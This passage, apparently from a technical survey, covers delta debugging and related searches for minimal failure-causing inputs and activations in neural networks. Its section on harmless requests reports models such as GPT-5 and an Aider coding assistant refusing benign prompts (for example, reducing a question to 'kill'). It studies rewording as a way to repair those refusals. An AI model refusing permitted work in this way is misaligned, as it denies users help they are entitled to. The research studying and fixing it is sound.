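On the eight units, dd starts with the empty case and the full one. Both halves pass, so step 2 makes {5,6,7,8} the new passing case. This case still passes when units 1 and 2 are added, but fails when 3 and 4 are added instead. It also fails when only 3 is added. After five tests, the passing and failing cases differ only in unit 3, and their shared context is {5,6,7,8}.

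A program that acts on each verdict as soon as it arrives needs only three tests, but it reaches a different answer. It keeps {1,2,3,4} as the passing case. Adding units 5 and 6 makes that case fail, but adding 5 alone does not, so the program reports unit 6. Both answers are correct, but neither shows that the failure needs two units.

When every verdict is a clear pass or fail, dd needs about log₂ N tests (at most eight for an image of 196 patches) and always ends with a single unit. This is true even without monotonicity, because adding units one by one turns the passing case into the failing one, so the verdict must change at some step. Unresolved verdicts slow the search and enlarge the result. In Zeller's tests of the text formatter nroff, one search took 473 tests, of which 390 were unresolved, and ended with a difference of 17 characters.

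dd is preferable when a similar passing case is available, when each test is expensive, or when the minimal failing case is likely to be large. A language model whose verdicts take several runs each is a good candidate. On the GCC crash, dd took 59 tests and found that deleting two characters, an assignment to the variable `i`, made the program compile. ddmin is the better choice when the engineer wants to know everything the failure needs, or when the shared context would be too long to read.

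### Repair sets overlap with sufficient sets

If the failure is monotone, every repair set shares at least one unit with every sufficient set, using both terms as in the toy filter example.

1. Suppose a repair set R and a sufficient set S have no unit in common. Removing R then leaves all of S in place.
2. S fails by itself, so by monotonicity whatever remains after removing R fails too.
3. But R is a repair set, so the remainder passes, which is a contradiction.

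The reverse also holds, even without monotonicity, when every verdict is pass or fail. If R shares a unit with every sufficient set, the units left after removing R cannot be a sufficient set, so they pass.

Logicians call minimal sufficient sets *abductive explanations* and minimal repair sets *contrastive explanations*. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies both ideas to image models.

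The relationship gives a way to list several patterns instead of stopping at the first:

1. Find one minimal failing pattern with ddmin.
2. Choose a set of units that includes at least one from every pattern found so far, and remove it from the full case.
3. If the rest still fails, shrink it. The result must be a new pattern, because every old one has lost a unit.
4. If the rest passes, the removed set is a repair set. Shrink it as well, and avoid choosing any set that contains it again.
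5. Stop when there is nothing left to choose.

The earlier message contains "prize" as well as "urgent" and "invoice". If the first search returns "prize", the message still fails after that word is removed, and a second search returns "urgent" and "invoice". The next choices are to remove "prize" and "urgent" or to remove "prize" and "invoice". Removing either pair makes the message pass, and every further choice would include one of these pairs, so the list is complete, with two patterns and two repair sets.

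The list can be long. If any four of eight units are enough for a failure, there are 70 minimal patterns, so an engineer will usually want to set a limit.

A unit that is a repair set by itself belongs to every minimal failing pattern. N tests, all run at the same time, can find these units before the main search starts. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, point out that units can be irrelevant one by one and still matter together, so it isn't safe to use the same tests to discard every unit whose removal makes no difference. In the message with "prize", removing any one of the three cues leaves the failure in place, but discarding all three would remove the failure.

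Without monotonicity, the relationship does not hold. In the four-unit case, {2} is sufficient to make the network fail, yet removing only unit 1 from the full case makes it pass. An engineer who knew only about that repair might blame unit 1, even though the network can fail without it.

### Removing one unit at a time

The simplest alternative to ddmin goes through the units in order and removes each one if the case still fails without it. The table compares this search with others for a case of N units.

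| Procedure | Guarantee | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| ddmin | 1-minimal | At best about 2 log₂ N, at worst N² + 3N |
| dd | 1-minimal difference | At best about log₂ N, at worst N² + 3N |
| One unit at a time, single pass | 1-minimal if the failure is monotone | N |
| One unit at a time, repeated until nothing changes | 1-minimal | At most N(N + 1)/2 |
| HDD, repeated until nothing changes | 1-minimal over the nodes of a tree | At worst of the order of N² |
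| ProbDD | 1-minimal if its assumptions hold | At worst of the order of N |
| Formal verification | Sufficient for all values in a stated range | About N proofs |

On the eight-unit example, a single pass takes eight tests, half as many as ddmin. Two more tests confirm that neither unit 3 nor unit 6 can be removed. When the case is large and the pattern is small, ddmin needs fewer tests than a single pass. If one unit among 1,024 causes the failure, ddmin needs at most 20 tests and a single pass needs 1,024.

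A single pass is enough for a monotone failure because a unit needed in a larger case is still needed in a smaller one. In a network, removing a later unit can make an earlier one unnecessary, so the search must repeat until a complete pass removes nothing. DD-CAM also has a one-pass variant for image classifiers. A practical advantage of a pass over ddmin is that the number of tests is known in advance.

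### Searches that follow the structure of the input

If the input is structured, a search can remove related pieces as a unit. *Hierarchical delta debugging* (HDD) arranges a program or document as a tree, with large blocks near the root and words or symbols at the ends. It shrinks the tree one level at a time, looking inside a block only if the block could not be removed. Perses also uses a grammar, the rules for what counts as valid input, to avoid testing invalid programs.

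In one example from *AutoDiDact* (Kumbhakern and Gopinath, 2026), delta debugging on single bytes took 232,803 tests to shrink a 95-kilobyte C program that crashed GCC to 45,061 bytes. It could not remove any more single bytes, because removing one bracket or changing one occurrence of a name made the program invalid. The paper's own method reduced the program to 151 bytes in 3,023 tests.

A smaller example shows each contribution separately. The compiler crashes on any call to a function named `trace`, and the search has to shrink 49 bytes of code around such a call.

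| What the search removes | Tests | Bytes left |
|---|---|---|
| Single bytes and groups of bytes | 111 | 36 |
| Whole words and symbols | 58 | 34 |
| Words, symbols and bracketed blocks | 47 | 25 |
| The same, then letters from every occurrence of a name at once | 62 | 17 |

In the first search, 103 of the 111 candidates did not compile. Such wasted tests are harder to notice with a classifier, because it produces no error message.

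Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair*, describe fitting a grammar to each new format as slow and error-prone. Instead, they had a language model write a version of ddmin for each of 20 programming tasks. In 95% of 200 cases, the resulting program shortened the failing input within a minute while preserving the failure. Kumbhakern and Gopinath infer the structure from the test itself. For example, their program inserts a space at each position to find out where one word ends and the next begins. Its results were about as small as those of HDD with a grammar, but it needed 3.85 times as many tests.

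The gains depend on input length. On inputs under one kilobyte, the method's results were still 30% smaller than those of byte-level delta debugging, but it used 1.79 times as many tests. Many prompts and single sentences are that short, so splitting them into words is often enough.

### Guessing which units matter

ddmin chooses its cuts by a fixed schedule. ProbDD, a probabilistic version from 2021, estimates for each unit how likely it is to be needed, and chooses the group whose deletion promises the largest reduction. If each unit has a 10% chance of being needed, the chance of deleting k units without losing the failure is 0.9^k. The expected number of deleted units is k × 0.9^k, which is highest for nine or ten units.

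If deleting ten units makes the failure disappear, at least one of them was needed. The probability that each unit is needed rises from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 0.15, and the best group size falls to six. If deleting a single unit makes the failure disappear, its probability becomes 1, and the search leaves it in place from then on.

This saves tests, but it treats whether a unit is needed as fixed. In the message with "prize", whether "urgent" is needed depends on whether "prize" is still there. In a network with negative weights, a needed unit can also become dispensable later. A final pass that tries to remove each remaining unit adds few tests and checks whether the result is 1-minimal. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* instead estimates how far the failure is monotone and uses that estimate to skip tests.

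### Proving that a set suffices

All the searches so far test a set with a single replacement for the missing units, such as zero or a mask token. A *verifier*, a program that proves statements about a network, can instead check whether the network gives the same answer for every combination of values that the missing units may take within a stated distance, usually written ε.

In the toy filter, "urgent" and "invoice" are enough as long as no other word has a negative weight. If "thanks" weighs −0.5, a message that contains the pair may still pass, so the proof fails. The verified set must then also include the absence of "thanks". Such a set can be larger than the minimal failing pattern because it lists required absences as well as required words.

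This definition restores monotonicity. Fixing an additional unit leaves fewer combinations to check, so it cannot break a proof that already holds. One pass through the units therefore gives a set from which no unit can be removed, provided the verifier settles every query. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also defines a set as minimal if removing any single unit loses the guarantee. The size of the set still depends on the order in which the search frees the units (lets them vary). Boumazouza and colleagues note that this is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which units matter, and the search is meant to find that out.

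The time each proof takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) uses an algorithm that runs only one check per input unit, but its first version still took hours, and a later version used a different kind of solver.

Boumazouza and colleagues reduce the number of slow, exact checks by calculating a safe upper bound on how much each unit could affect the answer. Suppose the predicted class leads one rival by 10 points and another by 20. Letting unit A vary could reduce the first lead by up to 2 points and the second by up to 8. The limits are 7 and 4 for unit B, and 3 and 3 for unit C. The procedure first frees C, which could reduce either lead by at most 30%, and then A. Together they could reduce the leads by up to 5 and 11 points. Adding B would raise the first figure to 12, which exceeds the 10-point lead, so B stays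 fixed. This calculation takes about a second or less for small networks, but the bounds can overstate a unit's effect and leave some irrelevant units fixed. A slower, exact verifier can then free these units.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents a way to handle verifier timeouts. The usual procedure keeps a pixel fixed after a timeout, as if it had proved necessary. The new method marks the pixel as unknown and lets it vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find a combination that changes the network's answer. The distinction between necessary and unknown pixels is the same as the one between "pass" and "unresolved" in delta debugging.

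The table gives averages per image. VeriX+ is an earlier method that frees units in batches.

| Network and task | Non-linear activations | Procedure | Features fixed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 20 | VeriX+ | 280 | 14 seconds |
| Fully connected, digits | 20 | FAME, then VeriX+ | 224 | 14 seconds |
| Fully connected, traffic signs | 20 | VeriX+ | 313 | 56 seconds |
| Fully connected, traffic signs | 20 | FAME, then VeriX+ | 333 | 9 seconds |
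| 3-layer convolutional, digits | About 25,000 | Usual treatment of timeouts | 248 | 45 minutes |
| 3-layer convolutional, digits | About 25,000 | Unknowns kept separate | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional, digits | About 230,000 | Usual treatment of timeouts | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| 7-layer convolutional, digits | About 230,000 | Unknowns kept separate | 457 | 1.2 hours |
| 7-layer convolutional, objects | About 230,000 | Usual treatment of timeouts | 731 | 7.1 hours |
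| 7-layer convolutional, objects | About 230,000 | Unknowns kept separate | 733 | 1.8 hours |

The first four rows come from Boumazouza and colleagues, and the others from De Palma and colleagues. The two groups used different computers and values of ε, so their times are not directly comparable. The figures for the largest network are based on only three images per task. Boumazouza and colleagues also obtained verified sets for a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that reportedly extends to any network without loops.

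The large sets are of limited use for debugging, because fixing 452 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a digit hardly narrows down the cause. With the usual treatment of timeouts, the verifier had not shown that any of those pixels was necessary. When the unknowns were kept separate, it did find a change of answer for 207 pixels. The largest of these networks has only 17 million weights, while one of the smaller Llama models has 3 billion.

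The stated range is also narrow. In the experiments on digits, ε was between 0.05 and 0.25, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A verified set guarantees the answer if the other pixels become slightly lighter or darker, but not if someone blanks them out. ddmin does blank them out, using one replacement value, so a set that passes one test may fail the other. The two tests would agree more closely if ε covered the full range from black to white, but then the verifier would have to consider every possible picture containing the fixed pixels.

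## Shrinking inputs to code models and language models

Researchers applied ddmin early on to neural networks that take program code as input. Code suits the method because a compiler can reject shortened inputs that are no longer valid, and a bug finder can check whether the part that should matter to the model is still there. Neither check works for language model prompts. Transcripts of AI agents are also difficult to shrink because rerunning part of a transcript may not reproduce the original behavior.

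### Programs flagged as vulnerable

A network that looks for security flaws in code can score well for the wrong reason. If the flawed functions in its training data tend to be longer than the sound ones, or use different variable names, the network may have learned to recognize the length or the names instead of the flaws. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested for this by taking functions that a network had correctly flagged as vulnerable and removing as much code as they could without changing the verdict. They then checked whether the remaining code still contained the flaw. If it didn't, the search had turned a correct answer into a false alarm.

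The units were tokens, here the names, numbers and symbols of the programming language. The search accepted a shorter function only if it compiled, the network still flagged it, and it contained either the original flaw or no flaw. The last condition excluded functions in which the deletions had introduced a new flaw. Suneja and colleagues checked for flaws mainly with Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it.

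In one of their examples, a function reserves memory for ten characters and then copies eleven into it in a loop. The search kept the reserved memory, the source text and an empty loop. The reduced function no longer copies anything, so nothing can overflow, but the network still flagged it.

They tested three kinds of network: a convolutional network that treats code like an image, a recurrent network that reads it token by token, and a graph network that works on the links between parts of the program. The functions came from three collections: about 475,000 generated functions from s-bAbI, 118,000 from the Juliet test suite for bug finders, and 6,728 from open-source projects such as OpenSSL. The search shrank more than 85% of the correctly flagged functions, and the average cut was between 39% and 46%. The table gives percentages of all the flawed functions in each test set.

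| Collection | Network | Flagged | Flagged, with the flaw still in the reduced code |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 95.4 | 58.4 |
| s-bAbI | Recurrent | 95.9 | 59.6 |
| s-bAbI | Graph | 99.7 | 62.7 |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 99.9 | 77.0 |
| Juliet | Recurrent | 98.6 | 76.0 |
| Juliet | Graph | 99.9 | 76.8 |
| Open-source projects | Convolutional | 54.9 | 46.2 |
| Open-source projects | Recurrent | 61.8 | 52.4 |
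| Open-source projects | Graph | 69.8 | 60.8 |

The graph network flagged 997 of every 1,000 flawed functions in s-bAbI. After the search shrank those functions, 627 still contained the flaw. The network still flagged the other 370, even though the flaw was gone.

Suneja and colleagues regard the last column as an upper limit, because the search may have missed a smaller set without the flaw. Functions that the search could not shrink may also inflate it, because they still contain their flaws. For the convolutional network on Juliet, the search could not shrink 534 of the 3,775 correctly flagged functions, mostly because they relied on Windows files that did not compile on the test machine. If the calculation counts these functions as detections that kept the flaw, leaving them out would lower the share of such detections from 77% to about 73%.

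When shrinking a function removes its flaw, the result shows that the network will raise the alarm without the flaw. It does not prove that the network ignored the flaw in the original function, since that function may contain another sufficient set that includes the flaw.

### Naming methods and finding misused variables

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, wanted to know how little of a program a network needs to make its prediction, and were not looking for a flaw. They allowed their tool, Sivand, to produce code that no programmer would write. Two of their networks, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predict the name of a Java method from its body. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, are used to find a wrongly used variable in a Python function and identify the one that belongs there.

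Code2Vec correctly predicts the name `onCreate` for one of the Java methods, which sets up a screen in an Android app. An experienced programmer could infer the name from the Android-specific calls, or from a line that calls the parent class's method of the same name. Sivand reduced the method to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, removing the Android-specific calls and the word `super`, which marks the call to the parent class. The remaining call to something named `onCreate` was enough for Code2Vec to predict the name.

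As the method shrank, Code2Vec's confidence fell from 1.0 to 0.46 after 18 steps, rose to 0.86 after 27, and ended at 0.79. The recovery is another sign that adding or removing units does not always affect a network in the same direction.

For the naming task, Sivand removed an average of 62% of the removable tokens with Code2Vec and 61% with Code2Seq. For the variable task, it removed 94% with the recurrent network and 89% with the transformer. These percentages exclude tokens that had to stay, such as every occurrence of a variable in the Python functions, because the network's output is a pointer to one of them. Counting all tokens, the reduced programs were roughly a fifth to a half of their original length.

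Rabin and colleagues also ran the search on wrong predictions, preserving the wrong answer, so the results are minimal failing patterns in the strict sense. Across all four networks, programs with wrong predictions shrank by an average of 64.8%, compared with 62.9% for those with correct predictions. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the size of a pattern whether the prediction is right.

An average search with the naming networks tried about 350 candidates, of which only 37 were valid Java, and took one to two minutes. With the variable networks, which accept invalid code, an average search took less than four seconds.

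Rabin and colleagues compared the surviving tokens with the tokens the networks weighted most in their attention step. The overlap was 64% for Code2Vec, 73% for Code2Seq and 86% for the transformer. These figures overstate the agreement, because chance alone produces some overlap. If half of a program's tokens survive, a random selection of the same size will contain about half of the survivors.

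### Harmless requests that a model refuses

Zhou and colleagues applied the search to ordinary questions instead of code. The failure they study is a model's refusal of a harmless request. For example, their search reduced the eleven-word question about a stuck Python process to "kill". They use the version of ddmin that tests only complements, first on sentences and then on words.

Suppose the model refuses every fragment that contains "kill" and answers all others. The search starts by splitting the question into two blocks and testing it with each block removed in turn.

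1. Without the first five words, "python process running in the background?" gets an answer.
2. Without the last six, the model refuses "How do I kill a", which becomes the current case.
3. Without "How do", the model refuses "I kill a".
4. Without "I", it refuses "kill a".
5. Without "kill", only "a" is left, and the model answers.
6. Without "a", it refuses "kill", and the search stops.

The model will likely reply to "a" by asking what the user wants. The test has no "unresolved" verdict for such replies and counts them as passes.

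A small language model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, serves as the judge, classifying each reply as a refusal or not. Zhou and colleagues checked it by having three safety experts label 400 replies from the searches, half of which the judge had marked as refusals. Measured against the experts' majority vote, the judge missed no refusals but wrongly marked six replies as refusals, so 3% of its refusal ("fail") verdicts were wrong. If errors are independent, a search that accepts four reductions in a row has about an 11% chance of including a wrong one.

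They ran the searches on six models, with prompts from two public collections of requests that sound riskier than they are. XSTest's prompts average about eight words, and a search on them took 10.6 queries on average. OR-Bench's prompts average about 18 words, and a search took 17.7. Trying to remove each word once would take about as many queries, so ddmin's large cuts save few queries on prompts this short.

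The fragments from GPT-5 all concern safety topics. Of the 994 that Zhou and colleagues grouped by meaning, 28% relate to illicit activity and 24% to cybersecurity. They take this as confirmation that the search finds what the model's safety training responds to rather than arbitrary words. However, the prompts came from OR-Bench, whose makers wrote them to sound risky, which weakens this evidence. Some fragments are also hard to interpret. For example, the words in "cover security cameras activities?" come from different parts of a sentence.

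A stronger test is to change only the located words in the full prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o to reword the fragment and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. For comparison, they also had the whole prompt rewritten. The table shows the percentage of refused prompts that the model answered after each kind of rewrite.

| Model | OR-Bench, located words | OR-Bench, whole prompt | XSTest, located words | XSTest, whole prompt |
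|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.1 | 50.1 | 72.4 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.6 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 92.3 | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 83.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.9 | 59.1 | 87.1 | 80.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57.0 | 73.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| Average | 52.0 | 63.9 | 86.4 | 82.8 |

Changing the located words stopped the refusal for most of the short prompts but only about half of the longer ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining refusals to other triggers elsewhere in the prompt. This fits how repair sets work, since a change succeeds only if it breaks every sufficient set in the prompt, and the search located just one. Some of the remaining refusals may also be justified, because OR-Bench contains harmful requests that its filter missed.

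Rewriting the whole prompt repaired more of the OR-Bench cases but moved further from the original request. The average similarity was 0.83, compared with 0.89 when only the located words changed, where 1 means the same meaning. The advantage of changing only the located words is less certain on XSTest, because the percentages suggest that each model had refused a few dozen prompts at most. For GPT-5, 77.8% and 83.3% would fit 14 and 15 repairs out of 18, a difference of one prompt.

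These results support the claim that the located words contribute to the refusals, but neither baseline rewrites an equal number of other words in the same prompt. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of finding the right words from the effect of softening any of the text. The second baseline, RASS, retrains the model instead of rewording the prompt. It repaired 61% of the OR-Bench cases with Gemma, slightly more than rewording did, but only 17% with gpt-oss-20b and 7% with Qwen3-30B.

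Zhou and colleagues also tried the repair on Aider, a programming assistant, running GPT-5 mini. Aider refused 191 of 482 harmless prompts about software. After the wording was changed, it answered 121 of those 191 (63%).

To save queries, their search reports only one fragment per prompt, which they call a minimal sufficient trigger rather than "the unique root cause". In the Python example, "kill" alone is enough to cause a refusal, but the model could have refused the full question because of "kill" and "running" together.

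### Shrinking a prompt that works

The same search can find the parts of an input that a correct answer depends on. Alfageeh and colleagues applied ddmin to a prompt containing a worked example of turning a programming task description into a numbered list of requirements and a logical formula. They removed parts of the example as long as the model still handled two test cases as it did with the full prompt. The result is a minimal *working* pattern, which an engineer can use to see what to leave unchanged when editing the prompt.

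They renamed the verdicts to fit this purpose:

- "Preserved" takes the place of "fail". The formulas for both test cases match those from the full prompt, and match again when the model repeats the task.
- "Lost" takes the place of "pass". The model no longer produces the required two formulas for a test case.
- "Unresolved" keeps its name and covers everything else.

Alfageeh and colleagues later ran each final prompt ten times with random word choice switched off. The prompts for Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-24B did not reproduce the original output every time, so one repeat was not always enough to rule out a chance match.

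Across twelve runs, covering six models at two settings for the randomness of word choice, the search removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, with a range from 38.4% to 87.3%. All twelve runs started from the same 1,749-character example, so the spread describes the models and can't be used to predict results for other prompts.

The search cut 72.6% of the notes explaining how one task in the example relates to the previous one. It removed less of the requirements' text (45.5%), the labels that number the tasks (42.6%) and the formulas (50.6%). Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that the models need the example's logical structure but not its prose. The difference is only one of degree, because the search also removed more than half of the labels that number the requirements. The standard deviations across runs are 17 to 28 percentage points for most parts of the example, about as large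 as the differences between the parts.

*SkillReducer* (2026) similarly shrinks the short descriptions that an AI agent uses to choose a *skill*, a stored set of instructions. It removes clauses from a description and tests whether the agent still chooses the right skill.

### Transcripts of agents

An *agent* is a language model that works in steps. At each step, it runs a command or edits a file, then uses the result to select the next one. The transcript of a failed run may have more than a hundred steps, and the step where the failure becomes visible may not be the one that caused it.

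Usually a person or a language model reads the transcript and names the cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects that a reader cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. For example, a classification based on 150 transcripts listed poor checking of results as a type of failure, although it was also common in successful runs. The paper's proposed standard is to restore the agent to a saved state and let it continue with a history changed only in the factor that the explanation names.

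Delta debugging meets part of this demand because it reruns shortened versions of a failed transcript instead of reading the full one. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system where one language model improves the prompts and tools of another. The system reruns subsets of the transcript's steps to find a small subset that still produces the same error. The median transcript shrank from 129 steps to eight. Another tool removes or replaces a single step and replays the rest to test whether the failure depends on that step.

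The search must require the same error because the tasks ask a coding agent to fix a known problem in a program, and the tests for such a task fail before the agent has done anything. A search that checked only whether the tests fail could therefore delete every step. Even with the stricter criterion, the search doesn't help when the agent failed by omission. If the agent never opened the faulty file, no subset of its steps contains the mistake.

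Replaying recorded steps also cannot explain why the model chose them. Eight steps may be enough to show how the agent's actions broke the program, but explaining a choice would require removing parts of the text the model had read when it made that choice, then running the model again to see what it chooses.

Wang and colleagues planted faults in transcripts to test how well a language model could locate them by reading. The model named the planted step or one next to it in only 57.3% of cases. The test didn't measure shrinking, which finds steps that are sufficient to reproduce the failure when rerun but doesn't identify which of them is the mistake.

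They also prove that further reading cannot always help. Suppose a command failed either because it ran out of time or because the agent gave it the wrong arguments, and each cause calls for a different repair. Let λ be the probability of the first cause. Let β measure how alike the evidence looks under the two causes, from 0 if it reveals the cause to 1 if it is equally likely under both. Whoever chooses a repair from this evidence alone will choose the wrong one with a probability of at least

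λ(1 − λ)β²

With equally likely causes and β = 0.8, the error is at least 0.25 × 0.64, or 16%, however often one rereads the transcript. Running a new check can lower the error. If ρ is the corresponding likeness for the results of one check, the lowest achievable error after several checks is at most ½β multiplied by the ρ of each check. Two checks, each with ρ = 0.5, lower this limit from 40% to 10%.

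The complete system solved 42.3% of the test tasks, compared with 39.2% for the strongest alternative. On newer tasks in five programming languages, the figures were 37.7% and 29.3%. The system also tests draft changes before adopting them and records which repairs lasted, so these gains don't measure how much the shrunken transcripts contributed.

The benchmark Who&When Pro also uses planted errors. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, its 12,326 labels come from replaying a run up to a certain point and inserting one error. The cause is therefore known, but it is always a single step. A method that does well on these cases may still miss a natural failure that happens only when two steps combine.

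Several related methods change one step without shrinking the transcript:

- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose one step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Because two steps can interact, it also offers an estimate that averages a step's effect over combinations with others.
- CausalFlow, which *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes in a survey of such work, looks for a minimal change to the steps that turns the failure into a success. In the terms used here, that is a search for a repair set.
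- *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces one earlier reply by the model in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages.
- *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits what the agent had in view at a single decision, on the grounds that rerunning the whole task is expensive and that later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

Changing one step at a time misses failures that either of two steps can cause by itself, whereas shrinking finds one of those steps. But shrinking a transcript can take dozens of reruns, and each rerun has to rebuild the files and programs the agent was working on.

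*TRIM* (2026) shortens the code changes that agents produce in successful runs and accepts a shorter version only if the task's tests still pass. One of its baselines runs delta debugging directly on the blocks of changed lines.

### Failures caused by length

Some failures have no small trigger. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that language models do worse on longer inputs even when they can retrieve all the relevant information and nothing in the input distracts them. The experiments covered five models and four tasks.

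Suppose a model answers a question correctly only when given 60 pages or fewer, whatever the pages contain. It fails on a 100-page file, and a search that deletes pages will stop at 61, because removing any one of them makes the answer correct. Those 61 pages are a 1-minimal set, but so are any other 61 pages from the file. Looking for a misleading passage in them will not explain the failure, just as the single character in the flex example did not explain the overflow.

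One warning sign is a large remainder that changes when the search groups the pages differently. Another test is to replace the deleted pages with neutral filler of the same length. If the model still fails, length is the likely cause. If it succeeds, something in the deleted pages mattered.

### How far the result depends on the model

In an example from Rabin and colleagues, two networks detect the same mistake but need different parts of the program. A Python function takes a file's `name` but passes the variable `mtime` to the command that opens the file, before `mtime` has a value. The version reduced for the recurrent network keeps that use of `mtime`, with `name` close by. The version reduced for the transformer centres on the later line that gives `mtime` its value. Rabin and colleagues connect this difference with the architectures, since a recurrent network relies mostly on neighbouring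 tokens and a transformer can combine distant ones.

Two networks with different patterns may still respond to the same things, however, because each pattern might work for both. A fairer comparison gives each model the other's pattern, as Alfageeh and colleagues did with their shortened prompts. The table shows the results with random word choice turned off.

| Model for which the search shortened the prompt | Characters removed (%) | Other models, out of five, that gave usable output |
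|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.3 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.5 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38.4 | 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 70.4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.3 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.8 | 4 |

In 22 of the 30 pairings, the second model produced output in the required form, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Eight pairings reproduced the original result perfectly. A prompt shortened for one model thus often works on another, but not reliably. Alfageeh and colleagues suggest that very short prompts depend on behavior specific to the model used in the search. In line with this, the shortest prompt, from Llama-3.3-70B, averaged only about 49% accuracy on other models.

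The failure of the Qwen-2.5-32B prompt also shows how much the search's settings can matter. At the higher randomness setting, the search for the same model stopped at about 97 tokens instead of 63, and all five other models could use the longer prompt, with an average accuracy of 93.4%.

Larger models tended to need less of the example. Across the twelve runs, each additional ten billion weights was associated with removing 4.3 percentage points more of the example, and size accounted for 54% of the variation in how much was removed. Alfageeh and colleagues report that model family accounts for 91%, and conclude that design and training matter more than size. But each of their six "families" is a single model measured twice, so the 91% mainly reflects the similarity between a model's two runs and cannot separate the effect of its design from that of its size.

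In the vulnerability study, the training data mattered more than the type of network. On the two artificial collections, the flaw survived in largely the same functions for all three networks, with an overlap of 91% on s-bAbI and 97% on Juliet. On code from real projects, the overlap was 49%. Suneja and colleagues suspect that the artificial collections contain regularities that all three networks learned in the same way. If so, finding the same pattern in a second network trained on the same data would not confirm that the pattern marks a real flaw, because both networks could have learned it from the same regularities.

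## Shrinking internal activations

Shrinking an input shows which words or patches trigger a failure. An engineer can run a similar search on the activations of a failing run to find which parts of the network turn those words or patches into a wrong answer. This search uses neurons, feature maps or tokens as its units instead of pieces of the input.

### Two questions about the same failure

An engineer can look for a sufficient set, which is a set of units that still produces the wrong answer on its own, or a repair set, which is a set of units that must take their values from a passing run for the wrong answer to disappear. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines both as search problems, named "sufficient circuit" and "circuit patching".

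The two questions can have quite different answers. Suppose a larger version of the toy mail filter has three neurons, A, B and C, and marks a message as spam if their activations add up to more than 1. The failing message is the one about the March invoice, and the passing message has "report" in place of "invoice".

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing message | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
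| Passing message | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If removing a neuron means setting it to zero, A and B together are sufficient, with a sum of 1.4, and so are A and C, with a sum of 1.2. No neuron is sufficient alone, and B and C together reach only 0.8. The failure therefore has two minimal failing patterns, A with B and A with C.

Giving A its value from the passing message lowers the sum from 1.7 to 0.9, and the message gets through. Doing the same to both B and C lowers the sum only to 1.6, which is not enough. So A alone is a repair set, and every other repair set contains it. C has the same activation in both runs, so replacing its value changes nothing, yet it belongs to one of the minimal failing patterns. Comparing two runs leaves out whatever they share, just as dd leaves the shared context of two inputs in place.

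### From program states to activation patching

The second question goes back to Zeller's 2002 work on the states of the compiler GCC. The method stops a passing run and a failing run at the same point, copies the values of some variables from one run into the other, and lets the program continue. Delta debugging then narrows down which copied values matter.

Activation patching does the same with a network. As a search for a repair set, it has five steps:

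1. Choose a passing input that resembles the failing one. For a language model, both texts should have the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart.
2. Run the network on the passing input and store the activations of one layer.
3. Run it on the failing input, overwrite some of that layer's activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Apply the test function to the output. If the verdict is "pass", the overwritten units are a repair set.
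5. Shrink the set by giving groups of units their failing values back, as long as the verdict remains "pass".

The last step is ddmin with "pass" and "fail" exchanged. It can start by overwriting the whole layer, because the later layers then receive the same values as in the passing run, provided no connection bypasses the layer. In the mail filter, the search restores the failing values of B and C and ends with only A overwritten.

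Patching can also insert values from the failing run into the passing one, and the two directions can give different results. If a high value in either of two neurons is enough to cause the failure, inserting one of them makes the passing run fail, but repairing the failing run requires replacing both.

A network is easier to patch than a program in one respect, because it has the same neurons in every run. Two runs of a program may create different variables, and someone has to decide which ones correspond. Repeating the search at successive layers gives a list of the units through which the difference travels to the output, a counterpart to Zeller's chain of causes.

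The result depends on the passing input. If the engineer had compared the invoice message with a holiday greeting, most neurons would have differed, and the search might have returned neurons that have little to do with invoices. Adolfi and colleagues define a more demanding version, in which the search must find a limited number of neurons whose values from one input make the network give that input's answer on every input in a list. If the list contains twenty honest messages that the filter marked as spam, a patch that works on all twenty is better evidence of a common fault than one that works on a single message.

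### DD-CAM: which units preserve a prediction

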